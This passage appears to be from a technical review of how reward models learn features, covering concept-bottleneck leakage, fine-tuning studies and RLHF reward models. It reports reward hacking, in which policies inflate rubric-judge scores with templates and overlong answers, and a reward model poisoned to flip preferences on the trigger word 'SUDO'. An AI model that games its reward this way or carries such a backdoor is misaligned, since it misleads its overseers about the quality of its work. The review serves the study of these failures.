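Joint training can raise accuracy through leakage, in which a concept score carries information beyond the concept itself and the label predictor exploits it. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a network that has to distinguish cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Suppose every animal has both, so that the true concept values are useless for the task. The network can still succeed by shifting its scores slightly:

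| | Fur score | Tail score | Concept loss | Label loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any animal, without leakage | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.2107 | 0.693 |
| Cat, with leakage | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.2112 | 0.018 |
| Dog, with leakage | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.2112 | 0.018 |

In this illustration, the label predictor subtracts the tail score from the fur score and multiplies the result by 100. That gives 4 for a cat and −4 for a dog, which a sigmoid turns into 98% confidence in the right answer. The shift raises the concept loss by 0.0005 and lowers the label loss by 0.675. Joint training would favor this shift even with a λ of 100.

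With the same numbers, leakage can spoil a correction. If somebody confirms that a dog has fur, its fur score rises from 0.88 to 1. The difference between the scores is then 0.08, so the network becomes more than 99.9% confident that the dog is a cat.

In sequential training, the concept predictor isn't trained to leak, because it never receives the label loss. But it might still assign fur a slightly higher probability on cats because they look fluffier, and the label predictor can learn to amplify that difference too.

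*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits. The researchers trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using images that contained no 4s or 5s. They then froze it and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's two concept scores. The true concept values were always "no", so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The "is a 4" score, for example, depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and this distance partly indicates which other digit the image shows.

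Rounding the scores to yes or no removes this route. On small datasets with uninformative concepts, *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) found high accuracy with graded scores and roughly 50% with rounded ones. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can still reveal a surprising amount about an image. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* calls its strictly sequential procedure "zero-leakage" because no gradient from the task reaches the concepts, but the digit experiment shows that blocking the gradient doesn't prevent leakage if the scores are graded.

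Havasi and colleagues measured the harm from leakage on the bird dataset. They used a strict measure of concept accuracy that requires all 112 concepts to be right at once.

| Training | Concept values passed on | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Graded | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Sequential | Graded | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Joint, λ = 1 | Graded | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Joint, λ = 0.1 | Graded | 47.9% | 82.7% |
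| Joint, λ = 0.01 | Graded | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Independent | Yes or no | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Independent, each concept predicted from the image and earlier concepts | Yes or no | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The last row is the method Havasi and colleagues propose. It predicts the concepts in turn, which lets the network learn how they are related, for example that an animal with scales won't have fur. This staged model came within one percentage point of the best joint model's accuracy on species and was far more accurate on concepts. Much of joint training's lead over the simpler staged models therefore came from a weakness in how those models predicted and passed on concepts, which designers can fix without training jointly. The extra computation makes each pass through the bird data take about 60% longer and each pass through a hospital dataset take seven times as long.

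The two studies disagree about whether correcting concepts helps sequential and joint models. Koh and colleagues found that it improved these models on bird data, though less than it improved independent ones, whereas Havasi and colleagues found that it made them worse. In Koh's main bird experiments, a correction moved a score to an extreme value seen in training, while Havasi and colleagues set the probability to exactly 0 or 1. This difference probably isn't the whole explanation, because corrections worked better when Koh and colleagues tried a joint model that passed on probabilities.

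Leakage remains an open problem. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists it among the five most important limitations of models that learn from concept labels. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures it as how much more information a predicted concept carries about the answer than the concept's true value does. A standard bottleneck model scored 0.052. Another design scored 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so a low leakage score doesn't guarantee that a model relies on its concepts.

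### When the list of concepts is incomplete

The bird experiments relied on an unusually complete list of concepts. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels by majority vote, and Havasi and colleagues say the resulting concepts contain all the information the image does about the species. An owner's list of features for a robot is unlikely to be that good.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested the effect of a missing concept using three independent quantities. The network had to predict whether at least two of them were positive, but it had concept labels for only two. A predictor given the true values of those two concepts scored 0.875, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A jointly trained network scored 0.999 because its scores for the two labeled concepts also encoded information about the third quantity. Joint training can therefore make up for a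 missing feature, but anybody reading the two concept scores would misunderstand what the network was using.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that, for this reason, useful models often need some leakage. An independently trained model with only 22 bird concepts identified 47.6% of birds. A jointly trained model that also had 500 unlabelled features identified 73.3%, and its concept scores were almost as accurate.

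Such models can learn to ignore corrections, because the unlabelled features may already contain the answer. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second label loss, calculated after replacing the concept scores with their true values. This trains the label predictor to use the concepts when they are right. On average, 4.3 of the model's five most heavily weighted inputs for each species were also among the independent model's top five, compared with 2.0 without the extra loss. Two independent models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5 of their top five.

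These results weaken the case for strict staging, because joint training kept the concepts usable while also learning information missing from the list. But Espinosa Zarlenga does not try to rule out that the leaked information includes spurious features. If a reward model's 500 extra features included the colour of the mug, the additional loss would not penalise the head for using it.

### Fitting the head before changing the features

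A designer who starts with good features can freeze them permanently, train the whole network at once, or train the head first and the whole network afterwards. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared these three options using the same pre-trained features and labels. They tested the classifiers on images like those in training and on ten datasets that differed from the training data, for instance with photographs instead of sketches, or satellite images of Africa and Europe instead of North America.

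| Training | Average accuracy, familiar images | Average accuracy, changed images |
|---|---|---|
| Head and features together | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head only, features frozen | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training everything together does badly on changed images because it alters the features only in the directions the training data cover. Suppose a robot's pre-trained feature is the mug's distance from the laptop plus its distance from a phone, each measured relative to a reference position. The owner's true reward is twice this feature. During training, the mug's distance from the phone stays at its reference value of zero, so only its distance from the laptop varies.

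If the robot trains the head alone, it learns a weight of 2, which is also right for the phone. If it trains everything together from a head weight of zero, the head and the laptop's weight inside the feature grow at the same time. With very small steps, they reach this result:

| Training | Laptop's weight in the feature | Phone's weight in the feature | Head | Reward per unit from laptop | Reward per unit from phone |
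|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Everything together | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| Head first, then everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

All three rewards fit the training data perfectly. Suppose the robot can move the mug 1 unit further from the laptop and 1.2 units closer to the phone. This lowers the true reward by 0.4 but raises the reward from the second row by 0.5, so a robot following the second reward makes the move. Fitting the head first prevents this, because the error is already zero when the features become free to change.

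Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two-layer linear networks. Their guarantee for the head-first method assumes perfect pre-trained features, so the evidence for ordinary features comes from the experiments. Stopping joint training early didn't solve the problem. Even when the researchers used the changed images to choose when to stop, joint training averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training the head alone.

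Freezing the pre-trained features was worse when the new images closely resembled the old ones. On one such dataset, training only the head scored 82.7%, while training the whole network scored 92.3%. Training the whole network could also do better on changed images if the pre-trained features were poor. So the advantage of freezing depends on good features and unfamiliar situations. Bobu and colleagues also found that SIRL's features worked best frozen.

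### Retraining only the head

A jointly trained network can also contain the right features and give them the wrong weights. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by training classifiers in the usual way, discarding the head, and fitting a new linear one on a smaller dataset without the spurious correlation. In their bird task, for example, most waterbirds originally appeared on water and most landbirds on land, so they trained the new head on equal numbers of every combination of bird and background.

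The table shows accuracy for the worst-performing group, such as waterbirds on land, and average accuracy across all groups, weighted by each group's share of the training data.

| Task | Spurious feature | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
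| Relation between two sentences | Words such as "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages fell because the spurious features had helped with typical examples. The learned features needed no further training. Even a network trained on images where waterbirds appeared only on water reached 94% worst-group accuracy on test images with plain grey backgrounds, although it scored 38.4% when birds appeared on the wrong background.

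Those bird networks started with pre-trained features, but the finding partly holds without them. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images with an easy digit above a harder picture. When the digit and the picture always indicated the same class in training, the networks relied entirely on the digit. A new head could still recover the harder feature when the pictures showed other digits or clothing, but it couldn't recover it well when they showed cars and trucks. Fixing that case would have required better features.

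Kumar and colleagues found that training on a task can damage features, while Kirichenko and colleagues found that the features were usually good enough. These results are compatible because the heads were trained on different data. Kumar's team never trained the head on the changed images, whereas Kirichenko's team trained a new head on examples that separated the real feature from the spurious one, so it could learn better weights for features that the old head had weighted poorly.

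### What carries over to rewards?

The results about fitting heads should carry over fairly directly to predicting preferences, since fitting a linear head is logistic regression in both cases. They suggest a way to repair a spurious reward without retraining the whole network. In the cube-picking test by Hwang and colleagues, the larger cube was always red in training. The owner could compare cases in which the smaller cube was red, and the robot could refit only the head. This would work only if the network had learned size as well as colour, and someone would have to find or create those cases.

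Classification accuracy is weaker evidence about behaviour, because a policy searches for ways to make its reward as high as possible, while nothing searches for images that do the same to a classifier's output. If the leaky formula from the cat and dog example, 100 × (fur score − tail score), were a reward, a policy could earn 50 by finding an image with a fur score of 0.90 and a tail score of 0.40, even though no training image scored above 4. Leakage that improves accuracy on ordinary test images could therefore give a policy something to exploit.

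The tests of changed images have the same limitation. The researchers chose those images, but training may steer a policy toward situations where its reward is wrong. The Reacher arm failed in this way even though its reward ranked nearly all test comparisons correctly.

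## What does evidence from language-model reward models add?

Chatbot developers routinely train a reward model on people's choices between answers, then adjust the chatbot to earn high scores from it, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Unlike image classification, RLHF shows what happens to a learned reward's features when a system searches for high scores.

### How the usual reward model gets its features

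*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design of a reward model. It starts with a language model that has already learned to predict text and to imitate good answers. The language model turns a prompt x and an answer y into a vector h, and a new linear reward head turns h into a single number. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss on comparisons between answers then changes both the head and the language model that computes h.

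A language-model reward model has most of its features before anyone compares two answers, which matches the timing of the feature-first approach. However, those features come from predicting text rather than from human input about which qualities of an answer matter, and training on the comparisons then updates them along with the head, as in joint learning. Because the head starts untrained, the procedure also resembles training the head and features together from the start, the option that did worst on changed images in the experiments by Kumar and colleagues.

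Pre-training can supply spurious features as well as useful ones. A network that predicts text well may represent whether a calculation is correct, but it may also represent how long an answer is and whether it flatters the reader. Yang, Yang and colleagues argue that a reward model can inherit the spurious features and amplify them.

### Over-optimisation and the features behind it

Suppose that the quality of an answer to some question depends only on its length. The training data contain answers of 100, 200 and 300 words, and the reward model fits a straight line to their quality:

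| Length in words | True quality | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5.3 |
| 200 | 8 | 7.3 |
| 300 | 9 | 9.3 |
| 400 | 8 | 11.3 |
| 500 | 5 | 13.3 |
| 600 | 0 | 15.3 |

The learned reward ranks the three training answers correctly. A chatbot that optimises it improves until its answers reach 300 words, then gets worse while its reward keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect, called over-optimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). As optimisation continued, a separate "gold" score that stood for true quality rose and then fell.

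Newer tests identify some of the features involved. The benchmark RM-Bench has a hard subset in which the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted than the better one. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, trained an ordinary reward model on 40,000 comparisons. On this subset, it chose the better answer only 33.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and its rewards had a correlation of 0.488 with answer length.

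The size of the bias depends on the comparisons used for training. In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary reward models from the same small language model on two sets of preferences. Accuracy on the hard subset was 13.6% with GPT-4o's choices between answers from various models, and 43.2% with an existing dataset's own preference labels. The bias can also favour short answers. On mathematics problems, Yang, Yang and colleagues found that standard reward models gave markedly lower scores to longer solutions.

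Small additions to the text can also reverse a ranking. In one example from *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a reward model correctly ranked 2 August 1776 above 4 July as the date the Declaration of Independence was signed. It ranked the wrong answer higher after the researchers added a warning to the right one and a reassurance that the wrong one was "helpful and safe".

### Keeping the features tied to language

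One way to limit the damage from joint training is to keep training the network on text. Zhou and colleagues retain the layer that predicts the next word and train it on answers from a stronger "teacher" model, while the reward head learns from preferences. Both losses change the shared network, so the text-prediction loss rises if features that help predict text deteriorate. This is meant to preserve the knowledge of language that the reward model needs for unfamiliar inputs.

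With GPT-4o as the teacher, Zhou and colleagues raised accuracy from 70.3% to 79.5% on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. On the hard subset of RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 13.6% to 32.2%. But their method also has the teacher correct rejected answers with minimal edits and score how much better each corrected version is, so these gains can't be attributed to the text loss alone.

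Duan and colleagues come closer to isolating it. They train every model on the same comparisons and include GRM, a 2024 method that regularises the network's hidden features with a text-generation loss. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, which was not used to train the models. Gemma and Gemma 2 are two generations of language models of about the same size. BNRM, in the last column, is Duan and colleagues' own method.

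| Starting model | Comparisons | Ordinary reward model | GRM | BNRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 40,000 | 64.5% | 66.8% | 72.5% |
| Gemma | 400,000 | 68.2% | 70.8% | 73.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 40,000 | 75.7% | 77.3% | 79.7% |
| Gemma 2 | 400,000 | 77.5% | 77.7% | 79.5% |

GRM's advantage over the ordinary model was modest, and almost disappeared with the newer starting model and more data. With 40,000 comparisons, starting from Gemma 2 instead of Gemma raised the ordinary model's accuracy by 11.2 points, more than either constraint did. Using ten times as many comparisons raised the ordinary Gemma model's accuracy by only 3.7 points. What the network learned before preference training therefore mattered a great deal, even though it was not frozen.

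### Using fewer features

BNRM, the Bayesian non-negative reward model, constrains the features more directly. It describes each answer by a list of factors θ and gives each factor a weight in Φ that is the same for all answers. The reward is

r(x, y) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K.

No factor or weight can be negative. The model treats them as uncertain, with prior distributions that favour values near zero, and training penalises departures from those priors. The network, factors and weights train together on the comparisons.

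Suppose one factor measures correctness and another measures length. A short, correct answer has θ = (2.0, 0.5) and a long, wrong one has θ = (0.5, 3.0). If both weights are 1, the wrong answer scores higher, 3.5 to 2.5. If the penalty reduces the weight on length to 0.1, the correct answer scores higher, 2.05 to 0.80. Duan and colleagues report that the weights corrected a ranking in this way in 25.5% of their test pairs and widened the margin of an already correct ranking in 64.9%.

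The penalty favours using few factors, but it doesn't depend on which ones people care about. If length predicted the training choices better than anything else, the penalty would remove it last. BNRM can therefore discard weak spurious features more easily than strong ones.

The results partly support the method. On RewardBench, BNRM trained on 1,000 comparisons matched an ordinary reward model trained on 20,000. On the hard subset of RM-Bench, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.488 to 0.123. But removing most of this correlation barely improved accuracy on that subset. BNRM's scores on the rest of the benchmark imply an accuracy of about 36%, compared with 33.6% for the ordinary model.

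Duan and colleagues also used a larger BNRM to train two chatbots, which they tested on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and other skills. They report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points, but the averages they give for the chatbots before this training are lower than the averages of the scores they list. Using the listed scores, the average rises from 67.5% to 75.0% for the first chatbot and from 62.1% to 62.3% for the second. Two benchmarks account for nearly all of the first gain, so this is weak evidence that BNRM improves behaviour in general.

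### Separating causal from spurious features

Yang, Yang and colleagues' method, CausalRM, splits the vector h into two parts. The reward head receives only the first part, z_c, which should contain whatever causes people to prefer an answer. The second part, z_n, should contain everything else, such as length and style. Besides the usual preference loss, training applies three kinds of pressure:

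- A second network must be able to reconstruct h from z_c and z_n together, so the split can't simply discard information.
- A penalty limits how much information each part carries.
- An adversary tries to predict people's choices from z_n, and the features change in whatever direction makes its predictions worse.

Yang, Yang and colleagues tested how this works when a spurious feature is strong. They added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. The phrase appears only in the preferred answer in 64% of pairs and only in the rejected answer in 4%. When just one answer has it, that answer is preferred 94% of the time.

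The adversary could use such a phrase to predict many choices, so training should push information about the phrase out of z_n. Because h must still be reconstructed, that information would then move into z_c, where the reward head can use it. The limit on information in z_c counteracts this, but it also leaves in features that predict choices well. CausalRM can't determine from the comparisons alone which predictive features are causal, just as the comparisons couldn't separate the mug's distance from its height.

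CausalRM nevertheless did well on this test. The next table compares it with a standard reward model and with InfoRM, which limits the information in h without splitting it. The first two rows use mathematics problems from datasets not used in training, and the last two use unfamiliar dialogue data.

| Measure | Standard reward model | InfoRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: better solution ranked first | 83.0% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
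| Maths: correct answers after optimising the reward | 83.1% | 49.9% | 89.6% |
| Dialogue: better answer ranked first | 59.7% | 59.8% | 62.3% |
| Dialogue: same, with the added phrase | 53.9% | 57.3% | 61.2% |

Before optimisation, the language model answered 80.0% of the maths problems correctly. Training on InfoRM's reward cut this to 49.9%, although InfoRM ranked solutions almost as accurately as the standard reward model. As with the simulated robots that Tien and colleagues trained, accuracy on recorded examples was a poor guide to behaviour. The result also shows that constraining a reward's features can make optimisation much more harmful. (The harm isn't inevitable. When Duan and colleagues optimised two chatbots with InfoRM, the average of the eight listed benchmark scores stayed within 0.2 points of its starting value for both.)

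CausalRM improved on the standard reward model by 6.5 points in correct answers, but by only 2.6 points in ranking accuracy. Another baseline, GoalRM, reached 88.5% correct answers without separating causal from spurious features. It trains the features with an additional loss that contrasts preferred and rejected answers. The evidence that constraining jointly trained features can help is therefore stronger than the evidence for CausalRM's explanation of why it helps.

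### Correcting a reward model after training

Developers can also leave the reward model unchanged and correct its scores afterwards. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* does this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the reward model's internal activity using many units, only a few of which are active at a time. These units often correspond to recognisable concepts.

The paper compares two corrections. One finds the units that become unusually active when somebody alters an answer's wording, and suppresses them. The other adds a learned correction to the original reward:

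corrected reward = r(x, y) + w · z(x, y) + b,

where z is the list of unit activities after rescaling. The weights w and the constant b train on altered pairs that the reward model ranked wrongly, with a penalty for changing the scores of unaltered answers.

The researchers tested both methods on pairs that a reward model had ranked correctly until they changed the wording, so accuracy without correction was zero by construction. The table shows results for an eight-billion-parameter reward model on pairs from a harmlessness dataset. The baseline suppresses a direction in the model's ordinary activity, without the autoencoder. RewardBench 2, on which the original model scored 87.0%, tests whether the correction affects other tasks.

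| Method | Paraphrased pairs restored | Pairs with added phrases restored | RewardBench 2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.0% | 10.3% | 87.0%, 85.1% |
| Suppressing units | 29.5% | 25.2% | 81.4%, 81.3% |
| Learned correction | 20.5% | 81.3% | 87.1%, 86.4% |

(The last column gives the score after correcting for paraphrases, then for added phrases.)

The learned correction worked well against added phrases and poorly against paraphrases. It neither damaged performance on other tasks nor improved it much. In another test, deliberately poisoned training data had made a different reward model reverse its preferences whenever the prompt contained the word "SUDO". Suppressing units restored the preferences for 95.1% of those pairs, compared with 21.3% for the learned correction.

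The correction is feature-first, since it learns the units without preference labels, freezes them and then fits a small linear layer. But the units describe a reward model that had already learned its features together with the reward. Like the retrained heads in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, the correction can change how the reward uses a feature but can't add one that the network never represented. The correction also requires someone to supply examples of the error.

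### Turning named criteria into comparisons

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces CROME, which, unlike these methods, uses an explicit list of the qualities that should determine an answer's reward, such as factual accuracy and relevance. A language model writes the list, then rewrites existing answers to make one quality better or worse while changing as little else as possible. Each original and its rewrite become a new training comparison.

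CROME also creates ties by pairing two answers with an unrelated question. If neither answer is relevant, a difference in length or style shouldn't affect the reward. The loss for each tie has the same form as FERL's equivalence loss for feature traces, so it is smallest when the two rewards are equal. The reward model trains on the original comparisons, the rewritten pairs and the ties together.

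Srivastava and colleagues compared CROME with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers to other questions. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench for reward models that score each answer separately.

| Starting model | Ordinary reward model | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
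| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 5.4% in average accuracy is relative to RRM. The gains over an ordinary reward model were larger, between 6 and 8 points in these tests. CROME did especially well on safety questions, but with two of the three starting models it was less accurate than RRM on the hardest chat questions.

CROME's rankings were also less sensitive to changes that preserve an answer's meaning, such as paraphrases and irrelevant comments. In the main tests with the 9-billion-parameter model, the version that reads both answers together beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change. CROME's accuracy was still substantially lower on the altered examples than on RewardBench, by about 20%, compared with about 22% for RRM.

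Srivastava and colleagues tested the effect of mild optimisation by generating several answers to each question and having each reward model pick the best. With 4 answers to choose from, GPT-4 preferred CROME's pick in 28% of cases and the ordinary reward model's in 14%. With 32 answers, the figures were 45% and 22%. The rest were ties. CROME's growing advantage is encouraging, because a larger set is more likely to contain an answer that a reward model mistakenly overrates. But picking from a fixed set puts much less pressure on a reward model than training a policy against it.

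CROME names the features first, then turns them into comparisons and trains the reward model on them end to end, without training or freezing a separate feature stage. Like Hwang and colleagues' experiments with reasons, it shows that information about features can improve joint training. The ties helped too, since every version of CROME that included them did better than one trained only on the rewritten answers.

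### Can a chatbot exploit criteria that people can read?

A stricter approach makes the reward depend only on named criteria. A concept-bottleneck reward model would do this by passing only its scores for the criteria to the reward head. Rubric-based reinforcement learning has a similar structure, but people or language models write the criteria and set their weights in advance. A language model acts as the judge and decides whether an answer y to a prompt x satisfies each criterion. The reward is

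R(x, y) = Σ w_k s_k(x, y) / Σ w_k,

where w_k is the weight of criterion k, and s_k is 1 if the judge considers it satisfied and 0 otherwise. The yes-or-no values block one route for the leakage that graded concept scores allow. But a policy can still exploit the criteria, or the judge's mistakes in applying them.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a language model with eight billion parameters on medical questions. In each step, the model wrote 16 answers to a question, and GPT-4o mini scored them against that question's criteria, which numbered about 30 on average. Training then made answers with above-average scores more likely.

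Every 20 steps, the researchers tested the policy on 1,000 different medical questions with criteria written by physicians. The training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that cost 20 times as much to use, graded the same answers using the same criteria. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

In a second experiment with science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Late in training, the policies mostly produced templates with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to a science question reached the maximum length.

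The list of criteria can describe quality poorly even when every item is clear. One question in the training data is about the age at which children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Its rubric has sensible criteria about age, but it also requires two synonyms for the condition to appear at least twice each. A policy can do this without making the answer more useful. Other criteria, such as being well organised, recur across many questions, so one template can earn points on all those questions.

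The judge is another weak point, because a readable criterion still needs something to detect whether an answer satisfies it. At step 600 of the medical experiment, the training judge accepted 87.7% of the criteria that earned points, while the stronger judge accepted 48.7%. Only the training judge accepted 41.5% of the criteria, and only the stronger judge accepted 2.5%. A developer who reads "the answer is medically accurate" in a rubric therefore can't tell from it whether the judge actually rewards accurate answers.

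The stronger judge can also be wrong, and the physicians' criteria may miss part of what makes an answer good. A fixed bias in either judge would only shift its scores up or down, so it wouldn't make one judge's score fall while the other's rose, though an error that grew as the policy changed could. The templates and overlong answers make a real decline in quality more likely.

### Changing the rubric during training

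As a remedy, Yang, Guo and colleagues propose ignoring a new random selection of the criteria at each training step. All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Tests always use the full rubric.

Suppose one answer beats the average by 4 points on a single criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of four criteria. Under the full rubric, both lead by 4 points. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both lead by 2 points on average, but the first answer loses its whole lead half the time, while the second does so only one time in 16. Training therefore gives a less consistent signal to an answer that relies on a single criterion. The researchers offer this as intuition, not as a proven explanation.

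The next table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies. The later scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped at each step | Medical, peak | Medical, later | Science, peak | Science, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Even with half the criteria dropped, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600. On the medical questions, the peaks were almost equal, so stopping the ordinary run near step 240 would have worked as well as dropout, but that would require an independent judge to show when the peak had passed. Dropout doesn't need an independent judge during training, so it is more useful to a developer who can't afford one.

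Dropping too many criteria was counterproductive: with about 60% dropped, the later medical score was 27.7%, slightly below the score without dropout. Another method, which gave more weight to criteria on which the 16 answers differed most, scored 27.0%. It may have concentrated the reward on the criteria that the policy was learning to exploit.

Random dropout also works less well when several criteria reward nearly the same thing. If three criteria all reward numbered steps and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and dropped each group as a unit, so that the reward for numbered steps disappears half the time. In their main comparison, this raised the later score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

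Most of these results come from single training runs, and the few repeated runs suggest caution. The researchers repeated two of the medical runs with a four-billion-parameter model. With half the criteria dropped independently, the later score was 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, compared with 23.2% in the single run without dropout. Dropping criteria in groups gave 25.1% and 25.9%. The 3.1-point gap between the two independent-dropout runs is larger than the 2-point gain from dropout in the main medical experiment, though smaller than the 7-point gain on science questions.

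The experiments in *Rubric Dropout* show that naming the criteria in advance doesn't prevent over-optimisation. They compare versions of the same rubric-based method and don't include a policy trained on an ordinary reward model, so they don't show whether a rubric delays over-optimisation or makes it less severe.
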